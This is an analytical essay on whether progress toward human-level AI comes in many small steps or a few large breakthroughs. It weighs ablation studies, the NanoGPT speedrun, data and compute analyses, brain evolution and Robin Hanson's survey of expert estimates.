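Smooth progress in AI does not prove that the innovations behind it are small. One reason is that jumps are measured in years of progress at the previous rate, so the same innovation counts as a smaller jump when progress is already fast. Suppose a new training method cuts the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of ten. If compute had been growing by 10% a year, the method would be worth 24 years of progress and would look like one of the great jumps in history. If compute had been quadrupling every year, the same method would be worth 1.7 years. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ten-year jump would require a gain of 140 points in one release.

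Frequent releases can also make one large advance look like several small ones. If a discovery raises a model's index score by 12 points when fully used, a company might try it in a small model, use it cautiously in the next one and exploit it fully two releases later. The public record would show four gains of three points each. AlphaGo's ratings would look smoother if DeepMind had published a new version every month.

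Averaging over benchmarks hides jumps in particular abilities. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. The same two models were only five points apart on Epoch AI's index. But a single benchmark can also exaggerate a jump, because if many projects are about equally hard, a slightly better model will pass many more of them.

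An innovation that improved everything at once would raise every benchmark together, so averaging could not hide it. The index is therefore decent evidence that no recent release has put AI as a whole years ahead of its trend. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if compute grew more slowly. The gaps between discoveries would then be easier to see, and a forecast that extended the curve could be wrong by however long the next discovery took.

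## Evidence from experiments on AI training methods

Performance records show how fast AI systems improved, but not which innovations were responsible. To find out, researchers can run an ablation, which means removing one component of a system, or swapping it for an older version, then retraining the system to see how much worse it does.

Researchers usually report the benefit of a new training method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs three times as much compute as the new one, the gain is 3x. For language models, performance often means the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text.

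These gains multiply, so logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit. If one method gives a 10x gain and another gives 2x, the total is 20x. The natural logarithms of the two gains are 2.3 and 0.7, which add up to 3.0, so the 10x method accounts for 77% of the log-efficiency gain and the 2x method for 23%.

### Replacing one component at a time

An earlier statistical study by Ho and colleagues estimated that methods for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where that gain came from. They built a very small transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), swapped in older components one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

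| Newer component | Older component | Gain | Log-efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.87x | 0.63 |
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87x | 0.63 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x | 0.36 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17x | 0.16 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale | LayerNorm | 1.09x | 0.09 |
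| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05x | Under 0.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency. Their gains were still quite unequal, with the top two accounting for about two-thirds of the log-efficiency gain in the table. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing a new component tended to report larger gains than later tests found.

The changes had a smaller combined effect than their separate results predicted. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four components at once, efficiency fell by only 1.33x, or 2.7x by another reading of the same training runs, whereas multiplying the separate results gave 3.43x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Combining many separately measured small improvements can therefore exaggerate how much progress they explain.

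### Two changes that matter more at larger scale

Small changes left most of the 22,000x unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some innovations become more valuable as compute grows. They mainly compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory, while a Transformer can look back at all earlier pieces directly.

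Researchers trained LSTMs and modern Transformers at a range of sizes. After they subtracted 1.9 for the part of the loss that no model can remove, the remaining loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is compute. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain therefore grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, and nearly doubles each time compute rises tenfold.

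In the experiments, the modern Transformer went from 6.28 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 to 26 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. The LSTM needs about 10^18 operations to reach the lower loss, and the paper's compute trend implies a budget of roughly 10^22 operations for 2023. Increasing compute by that factor of 10,000 would raise the efficiency gain from 26x to about 340x, close to the paper's extrapolated figure of 352x for replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

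The other scale-dependent innovation corrected a mistake about how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, advised developers with ten times more compute to make their models about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. The two methods work about equally well near 10^20 operations, but the newer one is 3.7 times more efficient at the paper's 2023 compute budget. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake went uncorrected until 2022 partly because it wasted little compute until training runs became huge.

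| Source of gain at 2023 compute | Gain | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352x | 5.86 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7x | 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6x | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 8.12 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the log-efficiency gain. Of the remaining 2.6x, an estimated 2x comes from mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. That estimate is taken from other papers and leaves about 1.3x for the smaller changes.

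This progress is very lumpy. If the remaining progress to human-level AI came in steps this unequal, the arrival date would be about as uncertain as if only two equal steps remained.

### How reliable the extrapolation is

The 352x figure comes from a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and its training took about 2 × 10^17 operations by the usual rule of thumb. The 2023 budget is about 50,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two fitted exponents 25% smaller or larger, while holding the curves to the measured results at 10^16 operations, they got totals from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent innovations still supplied most of the gain, so their large share is much more certain than the total. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930x, with 89% from the same two innovations.

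The estimate that the Transformer has a 352x advantage also depends on the choice of LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer design without improvements made after 2018, although they did check that a two-layer version performed worse. Without the Transformer, researchers would have kept improving the alternatives and would not have trained that LSTM on a 2023 budget. The Transformer's advantage over whatever they would have used by 2023 is therefore probably smaller than 352x.

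The estimate for mixture-of-experts may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites gains of 7x at 10^22 operations in one study and 20x at 10^20 in another, with the advantage still growing in both. Replacing the 2x in the table with 7x would reduce the Transformer's share to about 63% and give mixture-of-experts about 21%. Three innovations would then account for nearly all the progress.

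### A contest with 77 steps

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives nearly the opposite picture. Contestants try to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They start from the smallest version of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. METR reports that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31x speedup, or an average gain of about 4.5% per record, compounded.

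METR classified the records by how non-obvious the idea behind each one was. A shallow idea might be installing a newer software library or tuning a setting, and a moderate one took some expertise. Together, shallow and moderate ideas improved efficiency roughly 21x, which is 89% of the total 31x gain on a log scale. Ideas METR considered deep or breakthroughs improved it only about 1.5x.

The steps varied widely in size, and an idea's originality was a poor guide to how much time it saved. For record 12, a contestant switched to a newly released library called FlexAttention and gained 30%, worth at least six average steps. METR's example of a breakthrough is Muon, a new method for adjusting parameters that developers later used in large models such as Kimi K2. But Muon can't have gained more than about 1.5x when it first appeared in the contest, because that is the total for all the deep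 ideas and breakthroughs.

Ideas invented for the contest also gave smaller gains on average than borrowed ones. Techniques taken directly from papers or libraries produced a 6.7x gain, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and invented ideas 1.6x. About 20 records used invented ideas, for an average gain of roughly 2.4% each, compared with 5.4% for the others. Early contestants were mostly catching up with published research, so later ones had fewer easy gains left.

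Gundlach also analysed the contest, and METR cites his estimate that training a model of this kind became about 75 times cheaper after the original GPT-2 in 2019. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, separately found a 707x speedup on the same hardware, which includes running operations faster as well as needing fewer. When they count only the reduction in operations, both estimate an improvement of about 1.6x to 1.7x a year.

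### Why the contest and the ablations disagree

Most of the disagreement arises because the contest began with a Transformer, after the largest step in Gundlach and colleagues' table had already happened. Their fitted curves imply that, at about the contest's scale, an LSTM would need dozens of times as much compute as a Transformer to do equally well. If the contestants had started with an LSTM, switching to a Transformer might have been a single step as large as the 77 actual records combined.

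The contest also keeps the model small. Rebalancing model size and training text brings little benefit at that scale, as would any other innovation that only helps large models. Without the Transformer and the rebalancing, Gundlach and colleagues' results also consist of modest gains. The two sets of evidence are fairly consistent on how much small Transformers have improved since 2017.

The contest and the study by Gundlach and colleagues also select innovations differently. The study tested components that were already well known, so it could easily have missed hundreds of minor engineering changes. The contest accepts small improvements as long as they beat the record, and contestants can submit changes together or one at a time. It also measures time, so software that makes better use of the chips counts even if it doesn't reduce the number of operations.

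The contest's record omits failed attempts, which matters more for forecasting dates than for measuring the size of each improvement. If contestants tried 20 ideas for each success, the record shows how much the successes helped but not how much work went into finding them. A forecaster would need to know whether the number of failures per success was rising.

### Whether the Transformer was one step

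The history looks more like a series of rare breakthroughs if the Transformer counts as one innovation. Researchers had been adding attention, a mechanism for looking back at earlier text, to recurrent translation systems since 2014. Residual connections, which let signals skip layers, came from work on image recognition in 2015, and layer normalisation followed in 2016. The Transformer combined all three in 2017 and removed the step-by-step memory that recurrent systems used.

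If those three ingredients and the removal of the memory contributed equally to the 352x gain, each would be worth about 4.3x, and the largest step would supply 18% of the log-efficiency gain instead of 72%. The equal split is only an assumption, and testing it would require adding the ingredients to an LSTM one at a time and at several scales, which Gundlach and colleagues did not do.

A 2022 study by Bansal and colleagues found that Transformers and hybrids of Transformers and LSTMs improved with more data at about the same rate, so part of the Transformer may be enough to get much of its benefit. That wouldn't necessarily make progress less lumpy, because most of the benefit might come from attention, which would move the big step from 2017 to 2014. Or the ingredients may have done little for scaling until someone combined them, in which case a forecaster in 2016 could have known every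 ingredient and still not foreseen the gain.

The Transformer's benefits arrived over years. Forethought, using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, estimates that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 6x at 10^15 operations, 28x at 10^17, and 91x at the amount of compute typical when the Transformer appeared. The advantage grew further as developers trained bigger models. Anyone comparing new models with LSTMs would therefore have measured steady progress in algorithms even if nobody had invented anything after 2017. If compute grew 4.2-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the fitted curves imply that the measured gain would have risen by about half each year.

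Someone comparing the same models with ordinary Transformers would have measured no progress. Gundlach and colleagues stress this because it means a smooth curve of past efficiency gains doesn't show that researchers are making discoveries at a steady rate, or that they will make any more.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of text, so their total leaves out any gain from better data. For the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the gains from data and from model recipes in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For models trained with 10^19 operations, they found an efficiency gain of 12.0x from newer data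 and 3.7x from newer model recipes. On a log scale, data therefore supplied about two-thirds of the total gain.

As with the ablations, the separate gains overlap. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44x, but Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years.

Much of the improvement in data came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better. This resembles the accumulation of small improvements that Hanson describes, but the experiment had only one collection for each year, so it can't show how many separate ideas contributed. Progress was also uneven. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks consist mostly of questions in ordinary English.

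The advantage of better data may shrink in larger models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little room to store what it learns, so careful data selection helps it a lot, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering became less useful as compute grew, until not filtering worked best.

Small experiments can also underestimate the value of model recipes. A method that keeps a huge training run from failing will show no gain in a small run that would have succeeded anyway. Patel and Han think the main contribution of model research in this period was to make larger amounts of compute usable. If they are right, a compute-equivalent gain misses much of the research's value, because developers couldn't have used the extra compute without those methods.

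### Compute or better methods

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models that companies released from October 2022 to March 2025. It estimated how scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, varied with training compute, release date and developer. Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The compute used to train the top-scoring model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while improvements shared across the industry had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

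Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, appears to disagree in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his essay, he said that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations for training. But Vladimir Nesov noted in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest models, such as Claude Fable, could still have used more.

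The two claims rest on different measurements. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute the effects of anything that tends to increase with it, including innovations whose benefit depends on scale. If the Transformer helps large models more than small ones, their regression counts the extra benefit as an effect of compute. Shared progress is the improvement of newer models over older ones at the same compute, and the Transformer was already standard before their data begin.

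They also calculated compute from model size and the amount of training text, which leaves out most of the effort that developers now put into reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards successful answers. 机器之心 reports figures from Kaplan's essay that show how much this stage can matter. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss after the first stage of training, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, below o1.

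Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4.5 to represent the frontier at the end of the period they studied. That model depended unusually heavily on compute, so they might well have attributed more of the progress to methods if their comparison had ended with o1.

The ablations and the speedrun both use loss to measure performance, so they can't detect the gain from training models to reason, which Forethought thinks was probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. The 15.5-point difference between GPT-4o and o1 is about a year's progress at the recent pace of Epoch AI's index. That is a sizeable step, but well short of the jumps in the history of technology that equalled ten years of progress.

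Estimates of how fast methods improve vary enormously with what researchers measure.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Benchmark scores of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57x |
| Gundlach and Whitfill | Training a small GPT-2 model since 2019 | 1.6–1.7x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss at growing compute, 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| Ho and colleagues | Published language models, 2012–2023 | About 3x |
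| Epoch AI | Training compute for a given score on its index | About 6x |
| MIRI | The most efficient model at each level of ability, 2023–2025 | 16–60x |

The lowest figures come from small models trained from scratch. Epoch AI looks at finished models near the frontier, so its figure can include reinforcement learning and private improvements. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest range, which describes how quickly the compute needed to reach an old level of ability falls. Developers catching up can use techniques that weren't available to the first company to reach that level, such as training on a stronger model's answers, so this rate is weak evidence of how fast the frontier itself moves.

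Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold over the study period, but better methods contributed little to the top score.

The Transformer, the largest single step, accounts for a smaller share of progress when compute is included. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over a decade. They estimate that better methods contributed another 3.5 orders of magnitude, of which 2.5 came from the Transformer. The Transformer was therefore responsible for roughly a quarter of all progress in language models. Its 352x gain equals about four years of compute growth at 4.2-fold a year. The one-quarter share is better for Hanson's position than the 72% figure, since his claim concerns total progress. But compute grew smoothly mainly because companies kept spending more, so that smoothness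 is not evidence about whether ideas come in small steps.

### If progress depends on growing compute

Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning as well as for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling only the labour speeds up progress by 46%, doubling only the compute by 37%, and doubling both by 100%. A company that owes most of its progress to better methods could therefore still slow down if it stopped buying chips.

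*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which investment in compute also produces better algorithms, and METR's time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of compute. If a goal is eight doublings away and each takes seven months, AI systems reach it in 4.7 years. If compute instead grows at half the rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, each doubling takes 14 months and AI systems reach the goal in 9.3 years, even though researchers still have plenty of ideas.

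Progress in methods would also slow if many innovations only help at larger scale. Forethought calculates from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 at the growing amounts of compute that developers used. If compute had stayed at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. The Transformer accounts for nearly all of the 155-fold gain.

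Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the correction is much smaller for the figures that AI companies probably use. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, so training compute has little time to grow between measurements. Even in his invented example of a year in which compute triples, the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient at the new scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the old one, so about three-quarters of the log-efficiency gain would remain if compute had not grown. Forethought's correction is larger because it covers eight years, during which compute grew enormously. Davidson asks the companies to publish their measurements at both scales, which would settle the matter.

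More compute can also make an undiscovered idea easier to find. Forethought points out that in 2026 even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so the idea would have been hard to miss. If important discoveries tend to become obvious at certain levels of compute, their dates are less random than the single-breakthrough model assumes, and forecasters could learn something about them from plans for new data centres. But nobody can know in advance which levels of compute will make an important discovery obvious. Forethought concludes that past progress is a weaker guide to the future if each new scale makes different innovations possible.

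Human-level AI could arrive much later if compute stops growing. Suppose it requires the equivalent of 10,000 times today's training compute. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year and methods become 1.6 times as efficient each year, it arrives in just under five years. If compute stops growing and methods keep improving at the same rate, it takes about 20 years, and probably longer if researchers also run short of compute for experiments. The 10,000 is invented, but at these rates the second wait would be about four times the first for any other number.

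A slowdown in compute would also make the date depend more on rare breakthroughs. In that example, a new method worth 352x would bring human-level AI forward by about three years if compute were still growing, and by more than 12 years if it had stopped.

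## Evidence from brains and the structure of intelligence

Many of Hanson's opponents think intelligence is unlike other technologies, which would make the records of ships, patents and sorting programs a poor guide to AI. They suspect that a few general principles account for most of what minds can do, and that progress will look modest until somebody finds them. The human brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence, so both sides use it as evidence.

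### Minds as collections of tools

Hanson argues against a simple core by analogy with ordinary tools. He told AI Impacts that most of the value in industry, schooling and firms lies in specific tools, and relatively little in the most general ones. If minds are also collections of tools, and each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most progress towards human-level AI will come from small improvements to specific tools.

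He said that a mind with ten pieces could be simple, but each piece would be big, and that a mind with 100,000 pieces isn't simple. The number of pieces affects how predictable the arrival date is. If researchers had to discover equal pieces one after another, the standard deviation of the date would be 32% of the average total wait with ten pieces and 0.3% with 100,000.

Hanson suspects that people believe intelligence has a simple core because they picture it as academic brilliance. They think of the mathematician John von Neumann and infer from the elegance of his results that he must have been better than other people at about five basic things, not 100,000 small ones. Hanson thinks firms, nations and organisms provide much clearer evidence about what makes one competitor better than another, and that in these cases many small things make the difference.

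This may explain why academics overrate simple theories, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about minds. Hanson also doesn't show that a mind with many tools takes many innovations to build. A child learns thousands of words, each with a specific use, but nobody has to invent a new way of learning for each one. Engineers have many steps left if they must build every mental tool themselves, but far fewer if they can build something that acquires the tools. Either way, the number of tools doesn't determine how quickly the engineers will work.

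### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains but very different achievements. Hanson thinks this is because our ancestors became slightly better at things chimpanzees can nearly do. To learn by watching a neighbour, an animal has to observe closely, map the neighbour's movements onto its own body and control its hands precisely. Speech needed finer control of the mouth. Once our ancestors were good enough at these skills, they could pass on what they had learned, and knowledge accumulated. On this account, a human without culture isn't much more capable than a chimpanzee. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes a similar theory by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who attributes human brilliance to communities that share information across generations.

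This example is awkward for someone who doubts large jumps. Hanson himself says one change was probably more important than the rest, since many unrelated and unusual changes are unlikely to have happened in a short time. Even if that change to the brain was small, its effects were enormous, as in Rice's missing-gear case. Anyone forecasting from what apes had achieved until then would have had little warning.

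His account could also mean that human-level AI is closer. If culture supplied most of human ability, a machine that learns from human writing can start with much of what people took thousands of generations to accumulate. The remaining difficulty would be using that knowledge and adding to it.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues from the same history that small changes to brains can bring large returns. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner.

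Yudkowsky also sees no sign that each improvement took evolution much longer than the last. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so a mutation that let it do the same work with fewer neurons could have led to a smaller brain that used less energy. The brain grew instead, and Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms made additional neurons more valuable. He doubts that culture alone explains the human advantage, since chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between brains would probably still never understand linear algebra.

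This evidence concerns the payoff from improvements and is only weak evidence about how many there were. Natural selection had about five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, enough time for many small mutations. Hanson could therefore be right that the changes were small, and Yudkowsky could also be right that the returns didn't diminish. For AI, that would mean that the last part of the progress to human level need not be slower than the earlier parts, however many steps it takes.

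Yudkowsky warns that a problem's difficulty for evolution is almost certainly different from its difficulty for engineers, so evolution's timetable may not help predict when human-level AI will arrive. In a post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson put the origin of animal brains at about 600 million years ago, and five million years is less than 1% of that. But it doesn't follow that an AI with the abilities of a chimpanzee would be 99% of the way to human level. The appearance of intelligence on Earth also doesn't show that it was easy to evolve, because nobody exists to notice the planets where it failed to.

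### What comparative neuroscience supports

Hanson said that important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains would influence his view. The review *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports few differences in kind. Even Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which people need for language, have counterparts in other primates that seem to help them communicate. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) describes many differences of degree, including more neurons in the cortex, greater asymmetry between the two sides of the brain, and more networks connecting different regions.

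This mostly supports Hanson, although some of the differences are more than small adjustments. *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* compared the wiring of human, chimpanzee and macaque brains and found uniquely human patterns concentrated in the temporal and parietal cortex, in areas associated with language and social understanding. Whether new wiring counts as new architecture depends partly on the definition. AI researchers would probably say it does, since the Transformer was largely a new way of connecting familiar parts.

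*Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) proposes that humans gained a greater overall capacity to process information and share it between systems such as memory, attention and learning. More capacity can produce abilities that look entirely new. For example, an animal that can remember only three items can't recognise the pattern ABAB, but one that can remember four might.

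If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, going from chimpanzee to human ability may have needed more capacity and hardly any new principles. That would encourage people who expect bigger versions of existing AI systems to be enough for human-level AI. Their view conflicts with Yudkowsky's argument that evolution could have enlarged brains quickly if size were sufficient. His argument isn't decisive, because large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth harder, which could have slowed their evolution.

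Hanson's claim to AI Impacts that researchers who study human uniqueness largely agree with one another seems too strong. In *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, Laland and Seed (2021) write that human cognitive uniqueness "remains poorly understood". Comparing brains can't establish how many innovations there were, because one mutation may alter many regions and a single visible difference may depend on many mutations. Even if the change from chimpanzee to human was simple, AI researchers also have to match everything the two species share, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce.

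### A single learning algorithm

The similarity between human and chimpanzee brains is consistent with Byrnes's view, because the simple core he has in mind could be much older than humans. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and simulations based on these theories have had no practical use. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that Byrnes divides the brain into a steering subsystem and a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out with few useful abilities.

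The cortex isn't perfectly uniform. The prefrontal cortex, for example, is more elaborate in primates than in rodents. But Byrnes's argument requires only a learning method general enough to work in many areas, and human versatility is good evidence that one exists. A person who wants to do industrial design or steer a remote-controlled robot can learn how, without anyone redesigning the brain. Byrnes expects future AI to learn new jobs in the same way. If he is right, most of the separate engineering that Hanson's argument requires would be unnecessary.

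On this view, one central discovery might remain, followed by a modest amount of work. Byrnes guesses that once the new method does anything impressive, it will need between zero and 30 person-years of research to far surpass people. He also expects it to need less than a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. If so, researchers already have enough hardware, and they can't use the growth of compute to predict the discovery. In 2025 he thought the new method would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, but added that nobody knows.

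Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely depend on a breakthrough that people could have made many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. In his view, many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to find, and the core of intelligence may be like them. He expects language models to remain ordinary research aids, much like search engines. If they become capable researchers instead, they might find a better learning algorithm sooner than people would.

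Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that a simple idea can take a long time to develop. He wrote that a guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of modern language models, but that reaching their current abilities took many years of research. Finding the brain's algorithm might therefore be the start of a long series of improvements. Byrnes anticipated this objection, arguing that once researchers understood the general principle, they could use the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have already written on the brain's details.

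AI researchers may already have found much of the core. A reader of Byrnes's essay quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* points out that some deep learning systems develop internal representations similar to those in corresponding parts of the cortex. This is some evidence for Millidge's view, but different learning methods can arrive at similar representations if they learn from similar images. If Millidge is right, the discovery Byrnes is waiting for may already have been mostly made, and the arrival date of human-level AI depends on whatever else is missing.

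### Innovations and learned skills

Language models show why Hanson and his opponents can both seem right. Their architecture is fairly simple, yet after training they can translate, write programs and explain tax rules. Much of that ability probably consists of a huge number of specific patterns, as Hanson would expect of a mind. But engineers built a system that learned those patterns from text, rather than building them in one at a time.

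In 2019 Hanson said that examples of big innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. The Transformer, then two years old, is a good candidate for such an example, since it accounted for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

In a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading AI companies often find improvements that make training about 1.2x as efficient, sometimes find ones of about 2x, and occasionally find one of about 10x. It would take about 13 of the small improvements, compounded, to equal one 10x improvement. Byrnes, who wrote the essay, thinks some of these gains merely keep software working well on new chips. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, better learning algorithms have improved training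 efficiency by perhaps 10x since 2018.

Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues, mainly from experience, that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Byrnes gives the example of nanochat, a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this roughly 600-fold saving might consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from software tuning and 8x from better data. If these guesses are right, data contributed the most, about a third of the saving on a logarithmic scale.

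Improving training data can take many small steps. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on material from human experts, and a collection of worked legal problems or medical cases resembles one of Hanson's specific tools. But a single large collection of web text can teach a model thousands of skills that nobody selected individually. We therefore can't reliably estimate how many innovations produced an AI system, or how many are still needed, by counting the skills it has or lacks.

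Suppose human-level AI requires 10,000 skills and current systems have 9,000. If developers must prepare separate data for each missing skill and can add 200 skills a year, human-level AI is five years away, and everyone can track the progress. If AI systems help to prepare the data, it could take much less time. But if the missing skills all depend on an ability to learn from experience that current methods can't provide, developers may need only one innovation, which could come next year or decades from now.

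Byrnes thinks such an ability is missing. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, a summary of his revised series, reports his view that benchmarks and "book smarts" hide large gaps in language models' ability to plan and carry out long projects on their own. The rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects suggest existing methods have at least partly closed those gaps. But in a freelance project, a client decides what needs doing. Byrnes's own test is harder because an AI must found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without any human help.

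## Expert estimates of the distance left

Forecasters often ask AI researchers how much work remains before human-level AI, because neither the record of past innovations nor a list of skills shows this. Hanson did so, and his distant dates for human-level AI depend heavily on the answers, because progress in small steps makes the date predictable only to someone who already knows roughly how far the field has come.

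### Hanson's survey

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA. In 2012 he attended a conference on probability in AI and compared the field with what he remembered. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that researchers had covered 5–10% of the distance to human level in 20 years, at least in areas related to probability, and that progress hadn't noticeably sped up. A few others at the conference with 20 years in the field roughly agreed. He concluded that at current rates there was probably at least a century to go, "and maybe a great many centuries".

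Over the next five years he put the same question to experts he met at conferences and private events. He asked them to judge each field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier, because looking back makes it easy to pick out whatever has gone well. These are most of the replies:

| Field | Expert | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | None noticed |
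| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 10% | None noticed |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie | 20% | Not given |
| Language | Henry Kautz | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, Henry Kautz | Already at or past human level at the start | Not given |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi | 10% | Slower |
| Early visual processing | Timothy Meese | 5% | Slower |
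| Big data analysis | David Kelley | 5% | Faster in the last two or three years |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault | 5% | Faster in the last five years |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | Under 1% | Faster |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall | Under 1% | Not given |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt | Under 0.5% | Not given |

Hanson got his estimate of "two to four centuries" by extrapolating from these percentages. A field that covers 5% of the distance every 20 years would take 400 years to cover all of it, and one that covers 10% would take 200. He thought a broadly capable AI would take even longer, because it would probably need human-level ability in most fields, and his estimate was only for half of them to reach that level.

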